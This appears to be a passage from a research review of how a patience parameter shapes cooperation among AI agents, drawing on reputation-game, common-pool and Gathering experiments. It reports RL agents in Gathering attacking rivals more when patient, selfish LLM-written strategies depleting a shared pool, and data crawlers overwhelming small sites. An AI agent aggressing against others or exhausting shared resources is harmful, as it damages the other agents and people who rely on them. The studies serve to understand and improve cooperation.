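| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |

*Share of rounds in which the donor gave.*

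The eight models' average rate of giving rose from 32% to 66% and then to 86%. Some individual figures are very uncertain, because the researchers ran each case only five times and the runs often differed widely. GPT-4o Mini almost always gave, whatever β was, even when giving didn't serve the goal in its prompt.

The reasoning mode of DeepSeek-V3.1 followed the theory most closely. At a β of 0.1, it explained its refusal to give by writing that "future payoffs are heavily discounted". At 0.99, it wrote that refusing would save 1 unit now but ruin its reputation and make it lose 5 units each time it was a recipient.

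Patience alone wasn't enough to make agents give. Without public messages, none of the four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models ever gave anything, even at a β of 0.99. Refusing to give had no later consequences in that setting, so a patient agent had no future benefit to protect. These models also gave almost nothing when there were messages but the agents knew which round would be the last. This fits the theory of agreements backed by threats, in which patience helps only if others can see what an agent does and respond.

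The experiment shows that many models can act on an assigned patience level, but it doesn't measure how patient they are without instructions. The game also has no resource stock for agents to overuse.

### Many agents and one pool

AI agents already strain some shared resources. Programs gathering training data for language models have overwhelmed some small code-hosting sites, according to *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked three small models to write either selfish strategies or ones that served the group for several games, including one with a common pool. The models then turned these strategies into computer code, so the researchers could run games with up to 256 players without calling a model in every round.

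In the common-pool game, each player takes either a small share or twice as much. The stock fully recovers if everyone takes the small share, but is permanently depleted if everyone takes the large share in the first round. Strategies meant to serve the group chose the small share between 33% and 67% of the time, depending on the model, while selfish strategies chose it between 12% and 28% of the time.

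Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. The population reached 91% of the best possible result in groups of four but only 15% in groups of 64, where about four fifths of users ended up with selfish strategies. The researchers suggest that small groups do better because some happen to contain only restrained users, who earn more and attract imitators.

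The study did not vary patience, but its rules show why patience alone might not lead agents to conserve. Suppose one player takes the large share once while everyone else always takes the small share. That player gains immediately but leaves less to grow back. Even if the player is perfectly patient (β = 1), its own later losses cancel only about 35% of the gain in a group of four, and less than 2% in a group of 64, because the others bear the rest of the loss. The player would therefore still gain by taking more, unless the others responded by taking more themselves.

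### Why patience points in opposite directions

A higher β, meaning more patience, led to more attacks in Gathering, less depletion of the energy reserve by its computed users, and more giving in the reputation game. The experiments also differed in the options agents had.

| Experiment | Can an agent disable or exclude a rival? | Can it store what it takes from the stock? | Does restraint now bring benefits later? | Effect of a higher β |
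|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering (Leibo and colleagues) | Yes, for a time | No | No | More aggression |
| Energy reserve (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) | No | No, only its own surplus | Yes, the reserve refills faster | Less depletion by computed agents |
| Reputation game (Zhu and colleagues) | It can only refuse to help | There is no stock | Yes, through reputation | More giving by most models |
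| Common pool (Willis and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, the stock recovers | Not tested |

A plausible explanation is that patient agents invest more in whatever benefits them later. The only way to invest was by attacking in Gathering, by saving energy in the experiment with the energy reserve, and by helping others in the reputation game. Students showed the same difference. In a longer game, they chose conflict more often if it removed their rival for good, but cooperated more if the rival could respond.

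This explanation is inferred from comparing experiments, none of which tested it. The experiments also used different kinds of agents, which could matter. The Gathering agents learned from millions of steps of play, the energy result for β comes from computed agents, and the reputation game used language models with β in their prompts. Wolfpack doesn't fit the explanation well, because its patient agents cooperated less even though they couldn't remove anyone.

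A direct test would train the same agents on two versions of a game in which apples grow back faster when more are left, one with the beam and one without. If the explanation is right, greater patience should make agents pick fewer apples in the version without the beam and attack more in the version with it. A third version could let agents permanently fence off some trees, to test whether patient agents claim resources early. The closest thing to a claim in any of these experiments is the short time a Gathering agent has the apples to itself.
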